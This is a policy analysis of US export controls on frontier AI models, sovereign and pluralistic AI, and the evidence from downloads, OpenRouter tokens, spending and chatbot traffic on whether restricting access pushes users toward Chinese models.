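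A head start is worth much less to defenders if most of the flaws they find are still unpatched when it ends. Glasswing partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to Transformer.

Denying access may also keep Chinese models behind American ones for longer. Chinese companies have caught up partly by distilling American models, and Just Security expected limits on Mythos to slow that process without stopping it. If so, keeping a frontier model from the companies that develop substitutes matters more than keeping it from the people who use those substitutes. Anthropic's ownership rule does roughly that, at least where other American companies don't supply the developers instead.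 The June order also cut off those developers, but only by cutting off everyone else as well.

A weaker substitute can also come with weaker controls. An attacker using Fable 5 has to get past classifiers, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Nobody monitors a copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on a private server. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so pushing an attacker from it to GLM-5.2 in June very likely improved security. Pushing an attacker away from Fable 5 improved security only if its safeguards were letting through something the attacker couldn't get elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported bypass didn't provide anything of that kind. The security case for limiting Mythos is much stronger than the case for withdrawing Fable was, although Fable had far more ordinary users to lose.

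Limits on hacking help should also have a fairly small effect on which political values widely used AI systems carry. They most frustrate security researchers and attackers, who mainly ask about code. Those who switch to another model will notice differences in what it refuses long before they see what it says about political topics such as Taiwan.

Some officials would respond to dangerous substitutes by restricting those as well. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that in July the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he did not support a ban. An American ban would not stop a hacker abroad who had already downloaded the weights, but it could take a cheap model away from Thomson Reuters. The House committees' first recommendation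 was to build an American alternative. If people switch because of price and openness, a cheap American open-weight model would win back more of them than general access to Mythos would, and it would not need Mythos's hacking abilities.

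## The view that each society should choose its own models' values

Some people think a foreign ministry loses little when it replaces Claude with Qwen, though defenders and critics of American restrictions mostly agree that the United States loses something. They argue that American models, like Chinese ones, have a particular outlook, that no company should set norms for the world, and that open weights let a society adapt a model to its own language and law. On this view, a school in Jakarta that replaces ChatGPT with an unmodified Qwen has exchanged American defaults for Chinese ones, and it gains a choice only if someone in Indonesia can change them.

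### The case against a single default

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found many language models' perspectives skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. In *Why We Need Arabic Language Models* (2025), Kareem Darwish, who works on Qatar's Arabic model Fanar, argues that models trained mostly on English and other Western text tend to reflect Western assumptions.

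Even a scrupulous American company has to choose how its models handle questions about values by default. If a user in Manila asks how much of her salary a grown daughter should send to her parents, for example, a model can treat this as a question of duty or of personal independence. Filipinos can vote out a government that writes a bad school curriculum, but they have no vote on OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says it revises the document in light of what its staff hear from people around the world, but the company still makes the decision.

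National law is a weak substitute for that vote if a government can't enforce it abroad. Kevin Munger argues in *"Reciprocal" Digital Sovereignity* (2025) that tech regulation is "a dead letter" unless states are willing to enforce it on multinational companies. A government can more easily apply its law to a model that runs on a server inside the country.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, therefore wants governments to promote open-source AI. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argued that open models would allow for cultural and linguistic diversity and keep countries from being locked into one supplier's technology. China's government appeals to the same wish. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping pledged support for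 open-source models and for AI as an "international public good."

### What Singapore, the UAE and the European Union want

Governments mean different things by sovereign AI. Five days after the US government's order on Fable 5, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in a speech (*Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*, 2026) that sovereignty was a legitimate concern and that each country should decide how AI serves its citizens. But she called owning everything from chips to applications neither realistic nor helpful for most countries. She wanted governments to know enough about AI to govern it and to have a real choice of suppliers.

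Tan Kiat How, another member of Singapore's government, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that the country's SEA-LION models were meant to understand Southeast Asia, which has more than 1,200 languages and dialects, and not to compete at the frontier. SEA-LION's developers also trained SEA-Guard, a safety filter that checks for toxicity and self-harm from a Southeast Asian perspective. In GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, one of them explained that some of the region's values might differ from those in the tech giants' models.

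The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious goal. Hakim Hacid's institute in Abu Dhabi developed the open Falcon models, partly to capture cultural context that he thinks generic multilingual models miss. He defines sovereignty as "visibility into and ownership over the entire stack" (Alomar, 2025, *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language model*). Teo considers something close to this out of reach for most countries. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister, described the goal to Axios in softer terms, as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners."

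Nine days before the June order, the European Commission set out the EU's plans in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). It said that the EU relied on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The Commission wants technology to respect values such as human oversight and non-discrimination, and notes that elected institutions have written these values into EU law. On 19 June it chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (weights) in all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said Europe could match the best "while staying true to our values."

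Values are a sincere part of the case for sovereign AI, but so far governments have been much more specific about industrial policy. None of these governments says much about how its model should answer a contested question, and the Commission says far more about chips, data centers and investment.

### Pluralistic alignment

Research on pluralistic alignment, the design of AI to serve people whose values differ, is more specific. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model could be pluralistic:

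- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Asked about the daughter's salary, it would explain the case for duty and the case for independence. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective it has been given, such as Confucian ethics.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of Filipinos thought the daughter should send money, the model would say so 70% of the time.

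Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the last condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who would give it.

Ordinary training on ratings can move a model away from this target. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the answer about duty and that the pretrained model already gives it 55% of the time. The usual method converts the raters' split into a score advantage of about 0.2 points, the natural logarithm of 55/45. If β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the pretrained model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by about seven. The model then gives it 90% of the time, leaving only 10% for the answer that 45% of raters prefer. Sorensen and colleagues reported early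 evidence, from their own experiments and other work, that standard training reduces distributional pluralism.

Developers could collect and combine ratings in ways that preserve disagreement. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that they have little incentive to do so, because commercial products benefit from one consistent set of answers.

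This research supports the complaint about American models better than it supports national models as the remedy, because one steerable American model could in principle serve users in Manila and Copenhagen equally well. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives a model may adopt. The developer of a closed model decides this for all its users. Advocates of sovereign AI want to decide it themselves, and open weights give them a way to.

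A national model can also misrepresent its own country. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one of which favors an option by 80% to 20% while the other opposes it by the same margin. A model that gets both groups backwards still matches the national average of 50%. They found studies that tried to match a country's opinions or answer from its perspective, but none that met their criteria tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country.

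Even if a model can represent disagreement, users may not see it, and changing the developer's nationality wouldn't fix that. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), training on ratings encourages models to agree with whoever they are talking to, so an individual user may only ever see one side.

### A society's choice or its government's

A government that pays for a national model may also want to control the model's output about the government. In February 2026 Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, a company chaired by the UAE president's brother, on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government. The chatbot would be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped its output would match the monarchy's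 political line.

Emiratis who dislike that line have few ways to change it. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) describes how a Dubai newspaper sacked most of its employees for reporting on public discontent with energy prices. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* calls states' attempts to control AI an "elite-centered response" to the power of private firms. A state that takes power from an American company doesn't necessarily give any of it to its citizens.

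One reply is to make democracy a condition. Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), an interview with Cecilia Rikap, who writes about the power of technology companies, argues that tech sovereignty can succeed only if it starts with democratic choice. Rikap complains that companies now decide the direction of AI behind closed doors. This reply answers the objection for countries with free elections and a free press but concedes it for other countries.

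Another reply is that an American supplier does not rule out political control, since the Emirati project uses an American model. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI prohibits uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. It also says that localization may change a model's tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented," and that ChatGPT will tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. A national developer need not promise any of this. But OpenAI makes the commitments on facts and disclosure for products it offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version made for a government.

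Open weights could also help a government's opponents. Albergotti expects that models small enough to run on a phone will be harder to control than social media, because dissidents can share versions retrained to give answers critical of their rulers. These versions would help a determined activist more than a pupil whose school provides the official chatbot.

The objection seriously weakens the idea that a national model expresses what a society wants, at least under an authoritarian government. People there are better off if they can also use foreign models. OpenAI plans to keep offering its global ChatGPT in the UAE, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them. If the US government or OpenAI withdrew it, the loss would be greatest for people who wanted an answer that the official version wouldn't give.

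### Values nobody chose

Most countries that want a model of their own adapt an existing one, because this takes less data, computing power and staff than starting from nothing. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, SEA-LION's developers take an open model of the kind that Alibaba and Meta publish and train it further on 13 regional languages, and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION. An Indonesian user might therefore get an answer that a foreign company trained into the original model.

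Developers in Jakarta who retrain a model will quickly notice if its Indonesian is clumsy, but they may never ask it about Tiananmen Square. They also can't easily trace where an answer came from, because companies such as Meta publish the weights without all of the training data. A filter like SEA-Guard can block a harmful reply, but it can't supply history that the model leaves out. A country that retrains a model badly may therefore end up with one whose values it didn't choose and doesn't know about.

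Malaysia avoided the problem by having its ILMU model built from scratch. Fulcrum says this approach gives the most sovereignty but takes considerably more resources. Smaller countries can pool their resources. Sixty institutions in 15 countries are jointly developing Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. Those countries will have to compromise, so none of them can choose the model's values alone.

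The South Centre also wants developing countries to have the means to test and verify AI systems, and warns that access without the ability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion." In *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit* (2026), Teo suggested something like nutrition labels for AI applications, which would list what an application is and isn't good for. These labels would help less with inherited political answers, which the application's developer may not know about either.

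The most convincing reply is that a country renting a closed American model can inspect it even less than an open one, and can retrain it only as far as the developer allows. A lack of expertise is therefore a poor reason to prefer the closed model, though it does justify skepticism when a government describes a lightly modified Qwen as an expression of national values.

### Helberg's "synchronized mediocrity"

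Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, thinks most national AI projects are a waste of money. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), published eleven days after the June order, he uses the term "synchronized mediocrity" for a scenario in which forty governments each pay for a national champion in a market too small to sustain it. They would all rebuild last year's breakthrough while American firms worked on the next one.

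Helberg would rather have countries specialize and trade within Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI, chips and minerals. He offers 5G as a precedent. The United States had no national champion to make the core network equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the software above it. In his view, a country becomes sovereign by contributing new inventions and learning from its own experience, and it can do both with someone else's model.

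Teo would probably agree with much of this, since she also rejects owning everything. SEA-LION is a poor example of the duplication Helberg describes, because regional partners contributed data and developers in other countries can build on it instead of starting again.

His argument is also about profits and innovation, and he doesn't discuss values. The 5G comparison doesn't hold for values, because a language model writes the history lesson that a radio mast only transmits. A model a year behind at programming may still write a better history lesson for a Thai school.

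Helberg's advice also requires countries to trust that their American supplier will stay available. The day after his essay appeared, the senior EU official Roberto Viola described Europe's aim as trusted cooperation with the United States. But he warned that American limits on frontier models could make Europe more defensive by adding to fears that outsiders can switch critical technology "on and off" (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

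A national model's quality still matters to anyone who cares about values, because the model has no influence if people don't use it. Fulcrum considers adoption the key risk for sovereign models, given ChatGPT's head start and market share. If the national model is much worse, students will probably keep asking ChatGPT. An American export order or a ban by their own government could push them to the national model, but they would then be using it because they had no alternative.

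## What downloads, traffic and token counts say about who uses which models

No single count covers everyone who uses an AI model. Researchers count downloads of open-weight models, tokens that pass through a routing service, and visits to chatbot websites. These counts cover largely different groups of people. Chinese models lead in downloads and routed tokens, but American services were far ahead in chatbot website visits in August 2025.

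### Downloads

Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that its download counter goes up whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. A software company whose automated tests fetch the same small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, though nobody reads the model's output. A bank that copies a model to its own servers once to answer a million customers adds only one download. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

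Estimates of the Chinese share of model downloads vary a lot. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. It put the Chinese share at 17.1% and the American share at 15.8% for the year from August 2024 to August 2025. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, that year ran from February 2025 to February 2026, and the American share was 36.5%.

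The Chinese and American shares are both more than twice as large in the later figures as in those from six months earlier, mainly because the two calculations treat everyone else differently. About two-thirds of downloads belonged to neither country in the earlier figures, compared with less than a quarter in the later ones. The ratio between the Chinese and American shares barely changed. Chinese models had 8% more downloads than American ones in the earlier figures and 12% more in the later ones.

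Many of those other downloads are of models from unaffiliated developers, meaning individuals and loose groups without a clear national base. Hugging Face's spring report attributes 39% of 2025 downloads to them. Added to 41% and 36.5%, that makes 116.5%, so the calculation behind the 41% figure almost certainly excludes most of these developers or assigns them to countries.

Download counts by publisher can obscure whose training shaped a model's values, because unaffiliated developers often republish other people's models in a smaller or more convenient form. By August 2026, Hugging Face hosted 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The other copies still contain weights that Alibaba trained, but a count by publisher credits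 their downloads to unaffiliated developers. The publisher's nationality can mislead in the same way, since most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 were built on Chinese ones. Counts by publisher therefore probably understate how many people download weights trained at least partly by Chinese developers.

Lambert and Brand avoid some of these problems by tracking only about 1,500 prominent language models and classifying each by the headquarters of the organization that released it. In their data, which begin in November 2023, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Over the final twelve months, Chinese models gained almost twice as many downloads as American ones. This lead is much bigger than the one in Hugging Face's figures for nearly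 the same period, probably because Hugging Face also counts many older models that don't generate text.

Most of the Chinese lead comes from one company's models, Qwen, which accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads. All the other Chinese models together had fewer than half as many downloads as Meta's Llama.

Qwen's lead has grown since. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 3 billion, but its total includes other platforms. That total is also hard to compare with other counts because reports disagree about the period it covers. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing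 Meta, Google* (2026) reported that it covered only six months, whereas eWeek called it cumulative.

Figures in the same Hugging Face report suggest that downloads are a poor measure of how many conversations people have with a model. Only 1.5% of the site's model pages account for 99.2% of downloads, and models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. Models above 100 billion parameters, the size closest to the leading chatbots, account for 1%. One tiny model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Programmers use it to turn text into numbers so that a search engine can match similar passages, and it cannot write text that would express a view on a subject such as Taiwan.

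Downloads also don't show where the users are. Hugging Face's spring report found that people typically use models most in the region that produced them. An unknown share of Chinese models' lead therefore comes from developers inside China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services.

### Derivative models

Derivative models are better evidence of use than download counts. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen by August, compared with 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese base models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

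Both counts depend on uploaders naming the base model, and both omit derivatives that companies keep private. Hugging Face's larger total also seems to include format conversions like the GGUF copies, which involve no retraining. Lambert and Brand exclude conversions. This difference matters a good deal when judging whether Chinese political constraints survive retraining, because many "derivatives" have not been retrained.

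### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, models on OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. Six Chinese models processed 111.16 trillion and three American models processed 19.21 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

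OpenRouter's main chart lists the nine most-used models and groups the rest as "Others," which came to about 80 trillion tokens that week. The Chinese models among those nine accounted for 85% of the nine models' tokens and 53% of all tokens on OpenRouter. The true Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens could be anywhere from 53% to 91%, depending on how much of "Others" is Chinese.

Reports earlier in 2026 put the Chinese share at 46% or 61%, and different denominators probably explain much of that gap too. If the named models had carried three-quarters of all tokens, Chinese models with 46% of the total would have had 61% of the named models' tokens. Aigazine described the 61% as a share of OpenRouter's token usage without making clear whether that meant all tokens or only those of the named models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) labels its shares as covering the top nine only.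 Lambert and Brand use another denominator, the ten most-used open models, which leaves out Claude and ChatGPT's models. By that measure the Chinese share was already 72.7% in January.

The totals have grown so fast that old shares are of little use. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that in mid-September, Chinese models in the chart had 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, or 48%. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December list seven Chinese models in the top ten, totaling about 125 trillion tokens, and three American models, totaling about 22 trillion. One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed more than half of the top ten's tokens. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its volume in a week. Because one model's volume can change so quickly, a weekly national share may reflect a product launch more than any change in what countries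 prefer.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people encounter a model's values. A 300-word answer to a pupil's question about Taiwan is about 400 tokens. A coding agent, a program that uses a model to work through a task on its own, might process a million tokens in an afternoon of reading and rewriting files, as many as in 2,500 such answers.

OpenRouter's figures also exclude requests that go directly to the model's developer, through a cloud company or to an organization's own servers, as well as everything people do in consumer apps. For example, they don't count a large company's use of Claude if it buys access directly from Anthropic. Developers who pay for a service that makes it easy to change models probably also change models more readily than most.

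### Prices and spending

In August, *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. That would mean Anthropic's tokens cost about seven times as much, on average, as everyone else's.

The listed prices make that plausible. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, about 36 times as much. But V4 Flash is a cheap, fast model and GPT-5.5 is a flagship. Minevich put the price of DeepSeek's stronger V4-Pro at about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's. The gap was smaller still in The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter. It found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, and that this ratio had not measurably changed since 2023. Open Source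 Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that put open models at 20% of token use but 4% of revenue. That implies closed models earned about six times as much per token, close to the 5.6-fold gap in listed prices.

American models remain strong where customers spend the most. Writing and changing software was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter in November. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. The article appeared on a Chinese state website, whose publisher had little reason to exaggerate an American lead.

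Spending is a better measure than token counts for tracking American companies' revenue, but not for tracking which values users encounter, because a thousand history lessons on a cheap model cost less than one difficult programming job on an expensive one.

### Visits to chatbot websites

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study from the research organization RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated that American services received about 93% of the nearly 8.2 billion visits to the websites of major American and Chinese chatbots in August 2025.

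China's share jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Traffic to American services kept growing, so the jump doesn't seem to have come mainly from people leaving ChatGPT. Chinese services passed a 20% share in 11 countries, mostly developing countries or ones with close ties to China. By August, their worldwide share had fallen to at most about 7%.

Website visits track people's use of chatbots more closely than downloads or token counts do. But a visit could involve one question or fifty, and website traffic excludes phone app use. The 93% figure is also well over a year old, and usage can change a lot in a year. In late November 2025, only one Chinese model was among the nine most used on OpenRouter.

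Traffic to chatbot websites may shift more slowly. Wang and Siler-Evans put Chinese models at a sixth to a fourth of the price of American ones, but they note that most people use free versions and never encounter the difference. Moving to DeepSeek can save a lot of money for a programmer who pays for each token, but not for a student on the free version of ChatGPT.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or distorts | Latest figures | Source |
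|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on Hugging Face | Misses use of private copies; automated tests inflate it | Qwen 2.045 billion, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million (January–July 2026) | eWeek |
| Derivatives | Published models whose uploader names a base model | Misses private models; may include mere format conversions | Qwen 151,448, Google 82,506 (August 2026) | Constellation Research |
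| Tokens | Text processed through OpenRouter | Misses direct sales and consumer apps; favors long automated tasks | Chinese at least 53%, American at least 9% (16–22 November 2026) | Yicai Global |
| Spending | Money paid through OpenRouter | Same gaps as tokens; favors expensive models | Claude Opus 5.5 22%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% of the largest category (November 2026) | 陈 |
| Site visits | Visits to chatbot websites | Misses phone apps and models inside other products | American about 93% (August 2025) | Wang and Siler-Evans |

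### Developers and people who chat

Lambert and Brand argue that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. That seems right for countries but not for individual companies. Meta still had the second-most downloads in their March data, although its models had dropped to zero in their OpenRouter series by August 2025. Xiaomi went from zero to 27.2% of open-model tokens in about a month without a matching rise in downloads. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) has since called all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise."

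Even so, developers and chatbot users differ too much in which models they use for measurement error to explain the gap. Chinese models clearly lead among developers who download models or use a router, while closed American services led overwhelmingly among people who visited chatbot websites, at least in 2025. Chatbots probably get far more questions about history and politics than coding agents do, so the Chinese lead is largest in the uses where differences in political values are least likely to show.

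But developers' choices also affect the people who use their products. If a company builds a homework app on Qwen, pupils who use it may get Alibaba's version of Taiwanese history without visiting a Chinese website. RAND's figures would not include these pupils, Hugging Face might record a single download, and OpenRouter would count their tokens only if the company used OpenRouter. Nobody has published how many people read the output of a Chinese base model inside someone else's product. That number would be more useful here than any in the table.

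Visitors to DeepSeek's website also encounter its filters, which are not included in the downloaded models. A million visits and a million downloads therefore don't represent the same exposure to Chinese political constraints, even if a person made every one of them.

These figures don't show why people chose a model. By mid-July 2026, Chinese models had reached a record 58% of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter, according to Minevich, up from somewhat over 30% in February. The US government's order on Fable 5 fell within that period, but Xiaomi had also cut its prices by as much as 99% in May, and token counts can't separate developers who switched because of the order from those who switched because of price. Chinese models had also led American ones on OpenRouter every week since late April, more than six weeks before the order.

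Chinese models' share of tokens can grow without anyone switching from American ones. OpenRouter's total traffic was 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 and about 29 times that a year later. The three American models in the November 2026 chart processed more than two and a half times as many tokens as the entire platform had a year earlier. Developers may have kept their American models for the work they already did and given new, cheaper work to Chinese ones. These sources only report everyone's combined use. To find out whether customers switched, researchers would have to follow the same customers before and after they lost access to a model.

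## Whether denial itself moves users to Chinese models

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment on this question, because it was sudden and customers had done nothing to cause it. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June and, by its own account, received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, as Anthropic announced, after eighteen days off sale.

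Everyone lost access to Fable 5 at once, so researchers had no comparison group. If Anthropic had been able to tell American customers from foreign ones, only foreigners would have lost access, and a difference in what the two groups did next would have been fairly good evidence of the effect of denial.

The loss was also mild. Customers kept Opus 4.8 and the rest of Anthropic's models, and few companies had had time to build on Fable 5. The research firm Forrester expected Anthropic's direct losses to be limited for that reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the episode on a personal website. The June 2026 episode therefore tests only the brief loss of one new model, not the loss of everything a developer sells.

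### Reactions to the order

Z.ai reacted fastest. It gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, gives 16 June as the date it reached Hugging Face. So for the first three days after the order, only Z.ai's subscribers could use GLM-5.2. *Quantitative Analysis* also dates the release to 16 June, but Graylin and Rosenwasser date the open release to 13 June, when subscribers got access.

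Z.ai was clearly responding to the denial of access when it posted that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people." Its shares rose by over 30% in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Investors evidently expected Z.ai to gain customers, but the rise doesn't show whether users switched.

Rio de Janeiro's city government published its model on 14 June, two days after the order. Retraining and testing a model usually takes much longer, so the city had almost certainly chosen Qwen as its base while Fable 5 was still available, or before it existed. *Quantitative Analysis* describes Fugu, which Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk, as a small model that coordinates others. If so, export controls on those other models could still affect Fugu's customers.

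Japan suggested it might turn to another American company, OpenAI, to strengthen its cyber defenses, Gordon reported. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including those from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as well as "capable Chinese open-source models."

Individual users also talked more about spreading their risk than about leaving. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* that losing Fable 5 was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. In the same article, Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said that nobody buys from only one AI developer any more. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes the analyst Poe Zhao's forecast of "partial routing, not overnight replacement,"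 meaning developers would send some work to GLM-5.2 and keep the rest where it was. If most customers did this, a count of customers who switched would miss much of the change, and token shares would measure it better.

### Traffic on OpenRouter during the ban

*Quantitative Analysis* collected OpenRouter's daily traffic for 446 models and grouped it by vendor. The table below omits the week of 16–22 June. Its last three rows are sums and remainders calculated from the study's shares, and its last column gives the percentage-point change between the two later weeks.

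| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
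| **Three American vendors** | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.4% | −2.9 |
| **Five Chinese vendors** | 66.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% | −1.8 |
| **Everyone else** | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4.8% | +4.7 |

Between the week of the order and the last full week of the ban, Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, and the combined share of the five Chinese vendors also fell, from 67.6% to 65.8%. Z.ai rose from a reported 0% to 6.7%, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic's lost share was "primarily eaten by GLM," Z.ai's model family. But MiniMax lost 4.3 points, more than Anthropic did, and DeepSeek and Tencent together lost another five points. These figures show share shifting among Chinese models, with no net move to them.

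The token volumes support the same conclusion. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 29 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion and OpenAI's rose by about 0.6 trillion, while the three American vendors together processed roughly 9.4 trillion in both weeks. The platform's growth went about equally to the five Chinese vendors and to vendors outside the table. The totals don't show whether any particular customer moved from Claude to GPT, but if Chinese models took work from Claude, other customers must have brought a similar amount of work to American models.

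One fault in the table is that it omits vendors whose combined share of traffic rose from 0.1% to 4.8%. If all of these vendors were Chinese, the Chinese share rose by about three points instead of falling by nearly two.

The 0% for Z.ai is also wrong. The study's own daily figures show Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That is about 1.3% of all traffic in the week of the order, and adding it brings that week's total to more than 101%. With GLM-5.1 included, and counting only the companies in the table, the Chinese share rises from about 68% to 69%, a change too small to mean much in data of this quality. The study also gets two dates wrong. It gives Fable 5's return as 3 July instead of 1 July, and describes 16 June as the day after a ban that began on 12 June.

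Measuring from the week of 9–15 June exaggerates Anthropic's fall, because Fable 5 was on sale for about half of that week and its launch had pushed Anthropic's share up. Anthropic lost 3.1 points measured from that week, but 1.5 points measured from the week before the launch. About half of the apparent loss was therefore share that Fable 5 had added.

The daily figures allow a better test. From Saturday 13 June to Monday 15 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. GLM-5.1's traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, which suggests that losing Fable 5 did not by itself send developers to Z.ai. On Tuesday, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, combined traffic to the two GLM models jumped to 262 billion tokens, and on Wednesday it reached 600 billion. It later settled at about 330 billion a day.

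So the surge began with the new model, not the ban. This doesn't quite rule out an effect of the ban. Someone who had lost the best coding model available would probably not want a mediocre old one, and might have waited a few days and then taken up GLM-5.2 more eagerly than if Fable 5 had still been on sale. Early on, GLM-5.1 also received more of the surge than GLM-5.2, and *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine whether developers were trying it by hand or their software was sending it requests automatically.

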